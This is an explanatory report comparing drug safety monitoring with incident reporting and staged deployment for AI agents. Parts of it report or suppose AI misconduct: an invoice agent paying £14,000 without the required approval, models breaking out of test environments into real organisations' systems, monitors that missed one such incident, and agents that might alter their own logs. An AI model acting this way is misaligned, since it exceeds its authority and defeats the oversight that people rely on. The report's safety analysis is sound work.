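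A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found safety actions for a much higher share, 69%, of 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years. However, the study also counted ordinary new warnings on the label, which 33 of the drugs received. Six drugs received boxed warnings, four had safety announcements and two left the market for safety reasons, so at most 12 of the 52, or 23%, had an event of the kinds that Downing and colleagues counted.

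## How well does monitoring after approval find what trials missed?

When a harm too rare for the trials to detect occurs after approval, someone has to notice it, suspect the drug and tell the regulator. Regulators have long relied on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send in when they happen to notice a possible side effect.

### From a patient to a database

Suppose a woman's skin turns yellow three weeks after she starts a new drug. In the United States, she or her doctor can report this to the FDA or to the manufacturer, but neither has to. The manufacturer must pass on the reports it receives to the FDA. If the event is serious and unexpected, the eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires the manufacturer to do so within 15 calendar days, whether or not it thinks the drug caused the event. "Serious" covers death, danger to life, a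 hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is "unexpected" if the drug's label doesn't mention it, or mentions only something milder or vaguer.

| Who reports | US drugs | US vaccines | UK medicines and vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Doctors and other professionals | Voluntary | Must report certain events | Voluntary |
| Companies | Serious and unexpected events within 15 days, the rest every quarter for three years and then yearly | Must report every event they learn of | Serious suspected reactions within 15 days |

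American vaccine reports go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the CDC. Professionals must report certain events, including any that the manufacturer lists as a reason not to give another dose, according to the FDA's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Questions and Answers*. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, collects reports through the Yellow Card scheme. The MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme* tells doctors and patients that they can report a suspected reaction without proving that the drug caused it. The 15-day limit for companies comes from *Recording, reporting and assessment of pharmacovigilance data*, part of the UK's 2012 medicines regulations.

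The company's report on the woman with yellow skin would give her age, her dose and her other medicines. It would also record whether the problem went away when she stopped the drug and came back when she restarted it, which is often the best clue to the cause in a single case. FDA staff then code each event in a standard medical vocabulary so that a computer can count similar cases together. In Britain, doctors, pharmacists and scientists assess the reports alongside trial results and published research. MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance* says these assessments can lead to a new warning, a different dose or restrictions on who may take the medicine.

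### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has made these reports much easier to see. In August 2025 it began publishing drug reports daily instead of quarterly, according to HealthDay's *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events* (2025). On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaced the drug database FAERS and also displays the VAERS reports. Previously, the FDA handled about 6 million reports a year in seven databases.

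The launch didn't change what companies have to submit, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). Faster publication also doesn't make a report more reliable. BioSpace's *FDA To Publish Drug-Related Adverse Event Reports Daily* quotes the FDA's warning that "there is no certainty that a suspected drug caused the event".

In October 2026, the US health department proposed paying doctors to report suspected vaccine injuries and said it would require electronic health records to capture them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, spent years questioning vaccine safety before taking office. Payments could bring in real cases that doctors now ignore, but they would probably also bring in more illnesses that followed vaccination by coincidence, and researchers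 could no longer compare the number of reports with earlier years.

### Finding a signal in a two-by-two table

Regulators can't spot every pattern by reading millions of reports, so they use statistics to choose which patterns to examine. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Suppose a database contains these reports about an invented drug, X.

| | Liver failure | All other events | Total |
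|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | *a* = 20 | *b* = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 500 | *d* = 99,500 | 100,000 |

The ratio compares liver failure's share of the reports about X with its share of the reports about everything else:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 2% / 0.5% = 4.

If X were like the other drugs, about five of its 1,000 reports would mention liver failure, but 20 do. Analysts usually call such an excess a signal if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. Here it is about 41, so chance is a poor explanation.

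A PRR of 4 can't show how much X raises the risk of liver failure, because the table contains only reports. The 20 cases could have come from 10,000 patients or from 10 million, and the PRR would be 4 either way. Doctors might also give X mainly to heavy drinkers, who already had a higher risk of liver failure. A signal is a reason for the regulator to read the 20 reports closely, look for other explanations and, if it still suspects X, study patients' records.

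### How the ratio can mislead

The PRR can change a great deal while the danger from X stays the same.

| What happens | Liver failure among reports on X | Liver failure among other reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 20 of 1,000 | 500 of 100,000 | 4 |
| Doctor, patient and company each report every liver failure on X | 60 of 1,040 | 500 of 100,000 | 11.5 |
| News coverage brings in 3,000 reports of rashes on X | 20 of 4,000 | 500 of 100,000 | 1 |
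| A similar drug adds 10,000 reports, of which 1,500 are liver failures | 20 of 1,000 | 2,000 of 110,000 | 1.1 |

Regulators try to remove the duplicates in the second row. Removing them has become more important for outsiders who analyse VAERS. Until May 2025, its public files included only the first report for each patient, vaccine and dose, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*. They now also include later reports, so anyone who simply counts reports will count some patients twice.

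Publicity can create a false signal as well as hide a real one. The CDC says that when more people hear about a vaccine's side effects, they may report any health problem that follows a vaccination. If the news coverage had been about liver failure in patients taking X, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would have risen.

The last row illustrates "masking", which affected the search for side effects of Covid vaccines. Reports about the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines came to dominate VAERS, so reports about each vaccine made up much of the data the other was compared with. If both caused the same problem, neither stood out. The vaccinologist Helen Petousis-Harris explains this in *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (Tribe, 2026), a response to an investigation in the medical journal *BMJ*. The investigation alleged that US officials had suppressed experts'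 warnings about the monitoring.

The FDA's method failed to flag myocarditis, a rare inflammation of the heart that both vaccines can cause. Other analyses of VAERS and other monitoring systems found it in 2021. Petousis-Harris argues that the failure of one method doesn't mean that the whole system failed, or that vaccines caused all the reported conditions. The episode also shows why a regulator shouldn't treat the absence of a signal as proof of safety.

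### Most reactions go unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared spontaneous reports with the reactions researchers found by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some studies, but many of them still went unreported.

Newer estimates of the share of reactions reported vary widely. MHRA's *Yellow Card*, an appeal to doctors after a fall in reporting in 2018, estimates that the scheme receives reports of 10% of serious reactions and 2% to 4% of the rest. It warns against applying these figures to Covid vaccines, because so many people knew about the scheme by then. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Canada's monitoring programme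 had received reports of only 4% of these cases. But at one Australian hospital, staff had reported about 72% of severe skin reactions to drugs.

This variation makes it risky to correct for under-reporting by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor. Twenty reports would mean 500 cases if doctors report 4% of them, but only about 28 if they report 72%.

Some professionals never suspect the drug. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed 132 professionals, and 38% admitted that they hadn't always reported a reaction they suspected. Fifty-five had never reported one, and 43 of those said they had never noticed one, a problem that a shorter reporting form would not fix.

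### Six cases in 6.8 million doses

Still, a few reports are sometimes enough to prompt action. On 13 April 2021, the CDC and FDA recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine because of six cases among about 6.8 million doses. The patients, all women aged 18 to 48, had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain 6 to 13 days after vaccination. They also had unusually few platelets, which was strange because platelets are the blood cells that help to form clots.

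A rough calculation shows that the six reports were very unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose one person in 100,000 has a clot in these veins in an ordinary year, and one in ten of those patients also has a low platelet count. Among 6.8 million people, we would then expect about 2.6 such clots in two weeks, including 0.26 with low platelets. The chance of six or more with low platelets would be less than one in a million. This assumes that every case was reported. If some were not, six reports would be even less likely by chance.

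The circumstances also helped. The illness was severe enough to put people in hospital, where scans and blood tests revealed the combination. European regulators had linked similar clots to AstraZeneca's vaccine a week earlier, so doctors knew what to look for. And health authorities knew how many doses people had received, which the CDC says is unusual for vaccines.

The pause lasted ten days, which gave the agencies time to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients. By the end, investigators had found 15 cases among about 8 million doses, all in women, and the risk for women under 50 was about seven in a million. The agencies allowed vaccination to resume with a warning. By March 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases, or about three per million doses, and nine of them were fatal. In May it restricted the vaccine mainly to people who couldn't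 or wouldn't have another.

The main trial had given the vaccine to about 22,000 people. At three cases per million, a trial of that size has only about a 7% chance of including one. This trial did include one, in a young man, but a single case was not enough to distinguish a side effect from coincidence.

Suppose the vaccine had instead raised the risk of a heart attack by 10% for two weeks. Roughly three in 1,000 American adults have a heart attack each year, so 6.8 million people would normally have about 780 in two weeks. The vaccine would cause another 78, thirteen times the six cases that led to the pause. But each would look like any other heart attack, so few doctors would suspect the vaccine. If doctors reported 5% of all heart attacks after vaccination, the total would rise from 39 reports to 43.

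Spontaneous reports helped to expose the rare bowel blockage caused by RotaShield, but a placebo-controlled trial was needed to establish that Vioxx caused heart attacks. People in the chain's offices would report an agent that deleted the payment database. Nobody would notice if an agent made late payments slightly more common, because bookkeepers sometimes paid bills late before they had an agent.

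### Counting the cases that nobody reports

In active surveillance, researchers search the records of a defined population for adverse events, so they know how many people took the drug. They can find a heart attack that neither the patient nor the doctor connected with the drug.

A 2007 law required the FDA to build such a system for drugs, with data on at least 100 million patients by 2012. The FDA's system is called Sentinel. Insurers and health care organisations keep their own records but arrange them in a common format. When the FDA has a question, it sends each of them the same program to run on their records. They return mainly summary counts, so most personal details stay within the organisation. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC set up with several health care organisations in 1990, links patients' vaccinations to their later diagnoses.

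Suppose such a system covers a million vaccinated people. They would normally have about 115 heart attacks in two weeks. If the vaccine doubled the risk, they would have about 230, and researchers would almost certainly notice the difference. A 10% increase, to about 127, would still be hard to distinguish from chance.

Even when the number of patients is known, reports of side effects can mislead, because doctors may report them more often for some drugs than for others. Dabigatran, a blood thinner, went on sale in the United States in 2010, and the FDA soon received many reports of serious bleeding. Warfarin, the older alternative, also causes bleeding, but doctors have known this for so long that they may rarely report it. The FDA checked Sentinel's records and found fewer bleeds with dabigatran. For every 100,000 days of treatment, there were 1.6 bleeds in the stomach or bowel with dabigatran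 and 3.5 with warfarin, and 0.8 bleeds inside the skull with dabigatran and 2.4 with warfarin.

That quick check didn't fully account for differences between patients, and those on the new drug may have been younger or healthier. In 2014 the FDA published a more careful comparison of over 134,000 older patients. Dabigatran still caused less bleeding in the brain, but about 28% more major bleeding in the stomach and bowel. So the danger was smaller than the reports had suggested, but larger than the first search of the records had suggested.

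### Looking every week without constant false alarms

Researchers who wait a year before analysing the records leave a dangerous vaccine in use for a year. Checking every week is faster, but it gives chance more opportunities to cause a false alarm. If they test a harmless vaccine ten times at regular intervals, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the overall chance is about 19%. With 50 tests it is about 32%. (The chance grows more slowly than it would for separate experiments because each test includes all the earlier data.)

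A sequential test demands stronger evidence at each look, which keeps the overall chance at 5%. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed one for the Vaccine Safety Datalink. Let *c* be the number of cases so far and *μ* the number that researchers would expect if the vaccine were harmless. Whenever *c* is higher than *μ*, they calculate

*c* × ln(*c*/*μ*) − (*c* − *μ*).

The result grows as chance becomes a less plausible explanation for the extra cases. If the researchers plan to stop when the expected number of cases reaches ten, they raise the alarm when the result reaches about 3.47. The table compares this method with a single test run at a preset time.

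| Cases expected so far | Cases needed with a single planned test | Cases needed with continuous checking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | 16 | 20 |

Continuous checking needs a few extra cases before it raises an alarm, but it detects a large risk early. If a vaccine quadruples the risk, the sixth case arrives, on average, when researchers would have expected only 1.5, which is enough to raise the alarm. Merck's RotaTeq trial also checked after every case, for the same reason.

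The Datalink's weekly checks found a problem in 2008 with a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. The vaccine caused about one extra fever-related seizure for every 2,300 toddlers who received it instead of two separate injections. Many toddlers have these seizures anyway, and spontaneous reports are poor at detecting problems with such common events.

The same system did less well with myocarditis after Covid vaccination. Klein and colleagues (2021) analysed nearly 12 million doses and found no signal for any monitored outcome across all ages combined. Among people aged 12 to 39, however, they found about six extra cases per million doses in the first week. The harm was concentrated in young people, so combining them with older patients made it harder to detect.

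### Studies that come after approval

Reports and records can't answer every question, so regulators also ask companies to run phase IV studies, which take place after approval. A study might follow pregnant women who took the drug, test it in children, or randomly assign patients to it or an alternative. The 2007 law lets the FDA require a study of a serious safety risk and fine a company that doesn't carry it out. Companies also agree to some studies voluntarily.

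Many of these studies are slow. Woloshin and colleagues (2017) followed 614 studies that the FDA had required or companies had promised in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, little more than half were complete, and about a fifth had not started. Some delays are no one's fault, as when a disease is so rare that researchers can't find enough patients. But approval also weakens the incentives to complete a study. The company can already sell the drug, and a new study could reveal something that reduces its sales. Patients who can get the drug from their own doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

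### Approving first

These weaknesses matter most for accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. A drug can qualify by improving a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as tumour size, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out.

By 2022 the FDA had granted accelerated approval to 278 drug applications, according to the health department's inspector general. Confirmatory trials were still incomplete for 104 of them, and for 35 of those, at least one trial had missed its original completion date. A few trials were more than five years late. Medicare and Medicaid had spent over $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials.

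Liu and colleagues (2024) looked at 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for 43% of these uses. Companies had withdrawn 22%, and the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, in some cases without such evidence. Drugs without this evidence may still help patients, because their trials may have measured only tumour growth or may still be running.

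Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, shows how long a mistake can last. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on a trial with 463 women. American doctors soon began prescribing it, so the confirmatory trial had to recruit most of its 1,708 women abroad. Its results, released in 2019, showed births before 35 weeks in 11.0% of women on the drug and 11.5% on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested this, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023, four years after the results.

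The case for approving drugs early is still strong for some patients. Someone who will die within a year can't wait five years for a trial, and early approval gave people with HIV useful drugs sooner. The case is weaker when patients have good alternatives or when the drug could do lasting harm before the evidence arrives.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power to demand the evidence on time. The agency can now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months, and the FDA can withdraw a drug faster if the trial fails or the company doesn't make a proper effort to complete it.

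The chain would face a similar problem if it released its agent to all 200 branches and planned to audit the payments later. By then, no branch would still be using the old procedure for comparison, and the bookkeepers might have forgotten how to do the work themselves. The managers could instead start the audit before the release, keep 20 randomly chosen branches on the old procedure until the audit was finished, and decide in advance which results would make them withdraw the agent.

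## How does incident reporting for agents compare with drug safety reporting?

If a new drug unexpectedly puts a patient in hospital, the manufacturer must tell the US regulator within 15 days of learning about it. But if the chain's agent pays a builder £14,000 at year's end without asking, because compaction has removed the £1,000 limit from its context, nobody has to report the payment. This would almost certainly be true even if the chain were in California, New York or the EU. As of late 2026, the public learns about agent failures mainly from the press and from what developers choose to publish.

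### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both collect cases from many countries. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that both take their cases from news articles, so they lack the agents' logs and details of the agents' tools. The OECD's monitor gathers the articles automatically and uses AI to summarize each case and classify the harm.

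Their entries on Summer Yue's inbox show how little this can reveal. The AI Incident Database created its entry from a single article, nearly four months after the event. The OECD monitor classified the case as economic or property harm. Neither entry names the model OpenClaw was using or estimates how many other people had let it sort their mail. The press also had a special reason to cover this case, because Yue works on AI alignment at Meta, and it would probably not have reported the same loss if it had happened to an accountant.

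*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of recorded AI incidents is rising and that many of them involve agents or language models. But the use of agents has also grown quickly, so the count can't show whether an average run has become more dangerous. Doctors' reports of side effects have the same limitation, because they don't show how many patients took the drug.

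### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), four kinds of event count:

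- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

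New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same four triggers but allows only 72 hours to report. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe one did. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

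The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold, but it applies to different systems. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents. A tool that only pays invoices probably isn't high-risk. Serious incidents include a single death, serious harm to someone's health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadlines range from 2 to 15 days depending on the type of incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025).

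Sources disagree about when this duty starts. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the postponed dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which lists existing product safety laws. Pustozerova and colleagues write that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026 and that the EU postponed only the other high-risk requirements. Even if Article 73 already applies, it may have little effect yet, because Latvijas Banka says the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

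### Failures below the threshold

Most agent failures, including some very expensive ones, fall outside the American laws.

| Failure | Would California or New York require a report? |
|---|---|
| An agent pays the dairy twice | No |
| An agent deletes a company's payment database, at a cost of $5 million | No, the damage is too small |
| An agent breaks into another company's systems, injuring nobody and doing $10 million of damage | No, unless it also deceived its developer in the way described above |
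| 100,000 agents make the same mistaken payment, costing $2 billion in total | Unclear, since a mistake may be neither theft nor an escape from control |
| A developer loses control of a model, and one person is injured | Yes |

The third row resembles a real case. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law requires an annual review of the definitions that determine who counts as a frontier developer, but not of those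 that determine what counts as an incident.

### Drugs and agents side by side

| | US drugs | Frontier models in California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The manufacturer | The model's developer |
| Who may report | Doctors and patients | Any member of the public |
| What requires a fast report | One death, hospital stay or similar harm that the label doesn't mention | The four triggers above |
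| Identity of the product | Drug, dose and the patient's other medicines | No required field for the model version, tools or instructions |
| Number exposed | Not in the report | Not in the report |
| Evidence about the cause | Whether the problem stopped when the patient stopped the drug, and returned on restarting | No required analysis |
| Public access | Individual reports, updated daily | Anonymised summaries once a year |

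California's 15-day reporting limit matches the one for drug companies, but the thresholds for reporting are very different. American officials paused Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine after six cases of a rare clot. A rule that required more than 50 serious injuries in a single incident would not have brought those cases to their attention. This is only partly a criticism of SB 53, since its purpose is to warn the state of catastrophes, but no other American system collects reports of agent failures on that smaller scale.

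The duty to report also falls only on the company that trained the model. If a vendor builds an invoice agent on another company's model, neither the vendor nor its customer has to report anything. Agents also have no standard equivalent of a drug label for judging whether a failure is unexpected, although developers describe some known misbehaviour in the documents they publish with new models.

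California's reporting form must ask for only four things: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request. CalMatters (2025) reported that even the copies for legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later.

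### A useful report of one failure

Ezell and colleagues list what investigators need to know about an agent incident, and Pustozerova and colleagues add more after consulting 23 experts about attacks on agents. The table shows roughly what their proposals would produce for the builder's bill, using invented details. The last two rows go beyond their lists because they require a search of other runs and a new experiment.

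| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | On 30 December the agent paid a builder £14,000 without asking. The bookkeeper noticed on 4 January. |
| Harm | The chain disputes half the bill, and the builder refuses a refund. |
| Versions | Exact versions of the model, the program that runs it and the payment tool, with the date each last changed |
| Settings | 200,000-token context window, with compaction at 90% |
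| Instruction | "Ask before paying anything over £1,000", typed by the bookkeeper and absent from the system message |
| Tools and identity | The agent could read the mailbox and pay any amount, using the bookkeeper's login. |
| Human approval | Intended for every bill over £1,000. The agent stopped asking after the third compaction. |
| Course of the run | The third summary, at about message 1,540, left out the limit. The payment came at message 6,200. |
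| Exposure | In December, 40 runs lost some history to compaction and later reached a bill over £1,000. In 15 of them, the agent paid without asking. It always asked in 900 shorter runs with such a bill. |
| Test of the cause | With a simulated bank, the agent asked in all 20 replays with the limit restored, but in only 7 of 20 without it. |

The exposure row shows that only 40 of the chain's 12,000 runs in December met the conditions for this failure. Fifteen of those 40 runs failed, and that rate of more than a third makes the problem look more serious than the rate of one in 800 across all runs. A news report would include neither run count.

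The test in the last row, which is similar to one of Chen's, serves the same purpose as stopping and restarting a drug, but the chain can repeat the test many times without endangering anyone.

Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups. "System factors" come from how the developer built the agent, such as a program whose summaries omit users' limits. "Contextual factors" come from the task and its surroundings, here a huge mailbox and a payment tool with no limit of its own. "Cognitive errors" are visible faults in how the agent uses its information, such as overlooking a limit that is still there. Ezell and colleagues use this term without assuming that an agent has human-like thoughts. The builder's case involves the first two groups, so the chain could fix it by changing either the compaction program or the payment tool.

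Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording what an agent was allowed to do separately from what it did. An agent may be allowed to use 20 tools but use only two in the run that failed. They also recommend recording everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, since an attacker could plant a false note weeks before it causes harm.

### Searching the logs after an incident

Regulators can't go back and examine every patient who took a drug, but a developer can search old runs for failures nobody noticed at the time. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The company searched 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Within a day, it had found three incidents in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems during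 a cybersecurity test.

These incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, although four of the six were repeats of one test. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A system that relied on victims' reports would have missed at least those two incidents.

The first search also missed an incident. In September, Anthropic reported that it had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered these runs in August while gathering records for METR's independent review, and found a fourth incident, from January. The denominator of 141,006 runs was incomplete because it covered only the runs the company had thought to include.

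Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million records (about 2%) that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

It is reassuring that the search found all four known incidents, but four is a small test. A method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like. The initial scan could also have dropped a record that lacked the usual signs, and the review depended on a model's judgement. In a separate test, monitors that read models' reasoning would have missed one of the incidents because they concluded from the reasoning that the systems were simulated. The search couldn't cover records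 held only by customers or outside testers.

Logs may be deleted before anyone investigates an incident. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic normally deleted customers' inputs and outputs after 30 days, and some approved customers could arrange for the company to store nothing. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. If nobody looked for a January incident until August, its logs could be gone under either limit. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where failures are more likely or more harmful, for example when an agent can spend a user's money.

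A compromised agent might also alter its own logs, so the chain should store them where the agent can't change them and compare them with the bank's records.

### When the log doesn't give the type of failure

A complete count of failures can still mislead if it omits what kind they were. Suppose the chain's agent is either good or bad. A good agent fails once in 10,000 runs, nearly always by asking an unnecessary question, and makes an unapproved payment once in a million runs. A bad agent fails once in 1,000 runs, and half of its failures are unapproved payments. The managers start out 90% confident that their agent is good, and then see one failure in 5,000 runs.

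| What the log records | Confidence that the agent is good |
|---|---|
| One failure, type unknown | 99% |
| One unnecessary question | 99% |
| One unapproved payment | 62% |

Even a good agent has a fair chance of failing once in 5,000 runs, and a bad one would probably have failed more often. So if the log omits the type of failure, the single failure raises the managers' confidence in the agent. But a good agent almost never makes an unapproved payment, so their confidence should drop greatly if they learn that this was the failure.

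*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that conservative Bayesian inference doesn't remove this problem, even though it makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The paper studies software that decides whether a driverless car's safety system should intervene. This software can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger.

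Recording the type of failure made no difference until the software failed. In one example, it failed once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knew the type of failure then needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knew only that the software had failed needed about a thousandth as many, so the less detailed record made the software look far safer.

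With weaker prior evidence, an assessor who distinguished the two types of mistake might think it possible that good software never makes one of them. A single mistake of that type could then destroy all confidence in the software, and no number of later successes would restore it. An assessor who didn't distinguish the types could still regain confidence.

Salako and Muhammad suggest that assessors who don't know the types of failure should calculate their confidence for every possible combination and use the lowest. For the chain, that would mean treating its one unexplained failure as an unapproved payment. The study covers driving software with only two kinds of mistake, so its exact figures don't apply to agents. Agents can fail in many more ways, which makes a bare count of failures even less informative.

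Incident databases can lose the same kind of detail. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes of the same driverless vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. A simple classification could put both under "vehicle collision", even though they need different fixes.

### Objections to fuller reports

An agent's log can contain a customer's emails, bank details and medical information. Ezell and colleagues would therefore put only a redacted log in the report and keep the full one for investigators who ask for it. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports use broad categories instead of free text, so that each category contains enough cases to hide any one person. Broad categories also make counts misleading, so investigators would still need the detailed version.

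Companies also worry about trade secrets. A competitor might identify a company's incident by comparing published totals with other public information, and an attacker might cause an incident to force a disclosure. Limiting who sees the full report reduces these dangers. But the chain could report its settings and what happened during the run without revealing how the model was trained, so trade secrets are a weak reason to omit these details.

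A report could also help someone sue the company that filed it. New York's law lets large developers argue that another person or company was responsible. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this provision as the governor's attempt to soften the risk of liability. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, which requires reporting without punishing those who report, and removes identifying details. Even with such protections, a company could still face claims from its customers.

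A low reporting threshold could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. If one run in 1,000 went slightly wrong, Codex's users alone would generate 260,000 reports a year, even if each ran it only once a week. Drug regulators require fast reports only for serious, unexpected events and collect the rest periodically. Similarly, an AI company could promptly report any irreversible agent action that broke a user's explicit instruction and caused a substantial loss. For minor failures, it could send a quarterly count of each type, along with the number of runs in which that type could have occurred.

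## How should the stages of an agent's deployment be sized and gated?

Good incident reports help an organisation learn from a failure, and deploying an agent in stages can limit how many people the failure reaches. Before the organisation expands the deployment to the next stage, the agent must pass a gate, which is a condition set in advance. Several organisations already use gates, and we can use simple arithmetic to work out how much those gates can establish about an agent.

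### AI prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The app examines pictures of the patient's face, asks about their medical history and can prescribe skin treatments. The pilot lasts a year and covers mild to moderate acne, and patients with severe or complicated cases go to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The stages below come from *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (ABC News, 2026).

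| Stage | Patients | What doctors do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor | Not stated |

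To move to the next stage, the AI needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

By the rule of three, if none of 100 patients has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 500 patients, it could be as high as about 0.6%. If the app then treated 10,000 people, a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 serious events. Acne creams are unlikely to be that dangerous, but the evidence for this comes mostly from decades of experience with them rather than from the pilot.

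The agreement target is also a loose test over only the first 100 cases. An AI that disagrees with the doctors in five of them passes, although its true disagreement rate could be about 10%. An AI with a true rate of 7% has a 29% chance of passing.

Utah's earlier pilots renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires doctors to review the first 250 patients' renewals beforehand, the next 1,000 patients' afterwards, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. It lists what Doctronic must measure, including agreement with doctors, but sets no pass marks. Under a later agreement, Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines, needs over 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.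 If Legion only just passes, its true disagreement rate could still be about 3.6% after the first stage and 1.6% after the second.

However, a doctor can disagree with the AI even when the AI is right. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that in early results from Doctronic, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors agree on only 96% of cases, even a perfect system may not reach a 98% agreement target. Nolla's first stage can measure how often doctors agree because two of them review each case separately.

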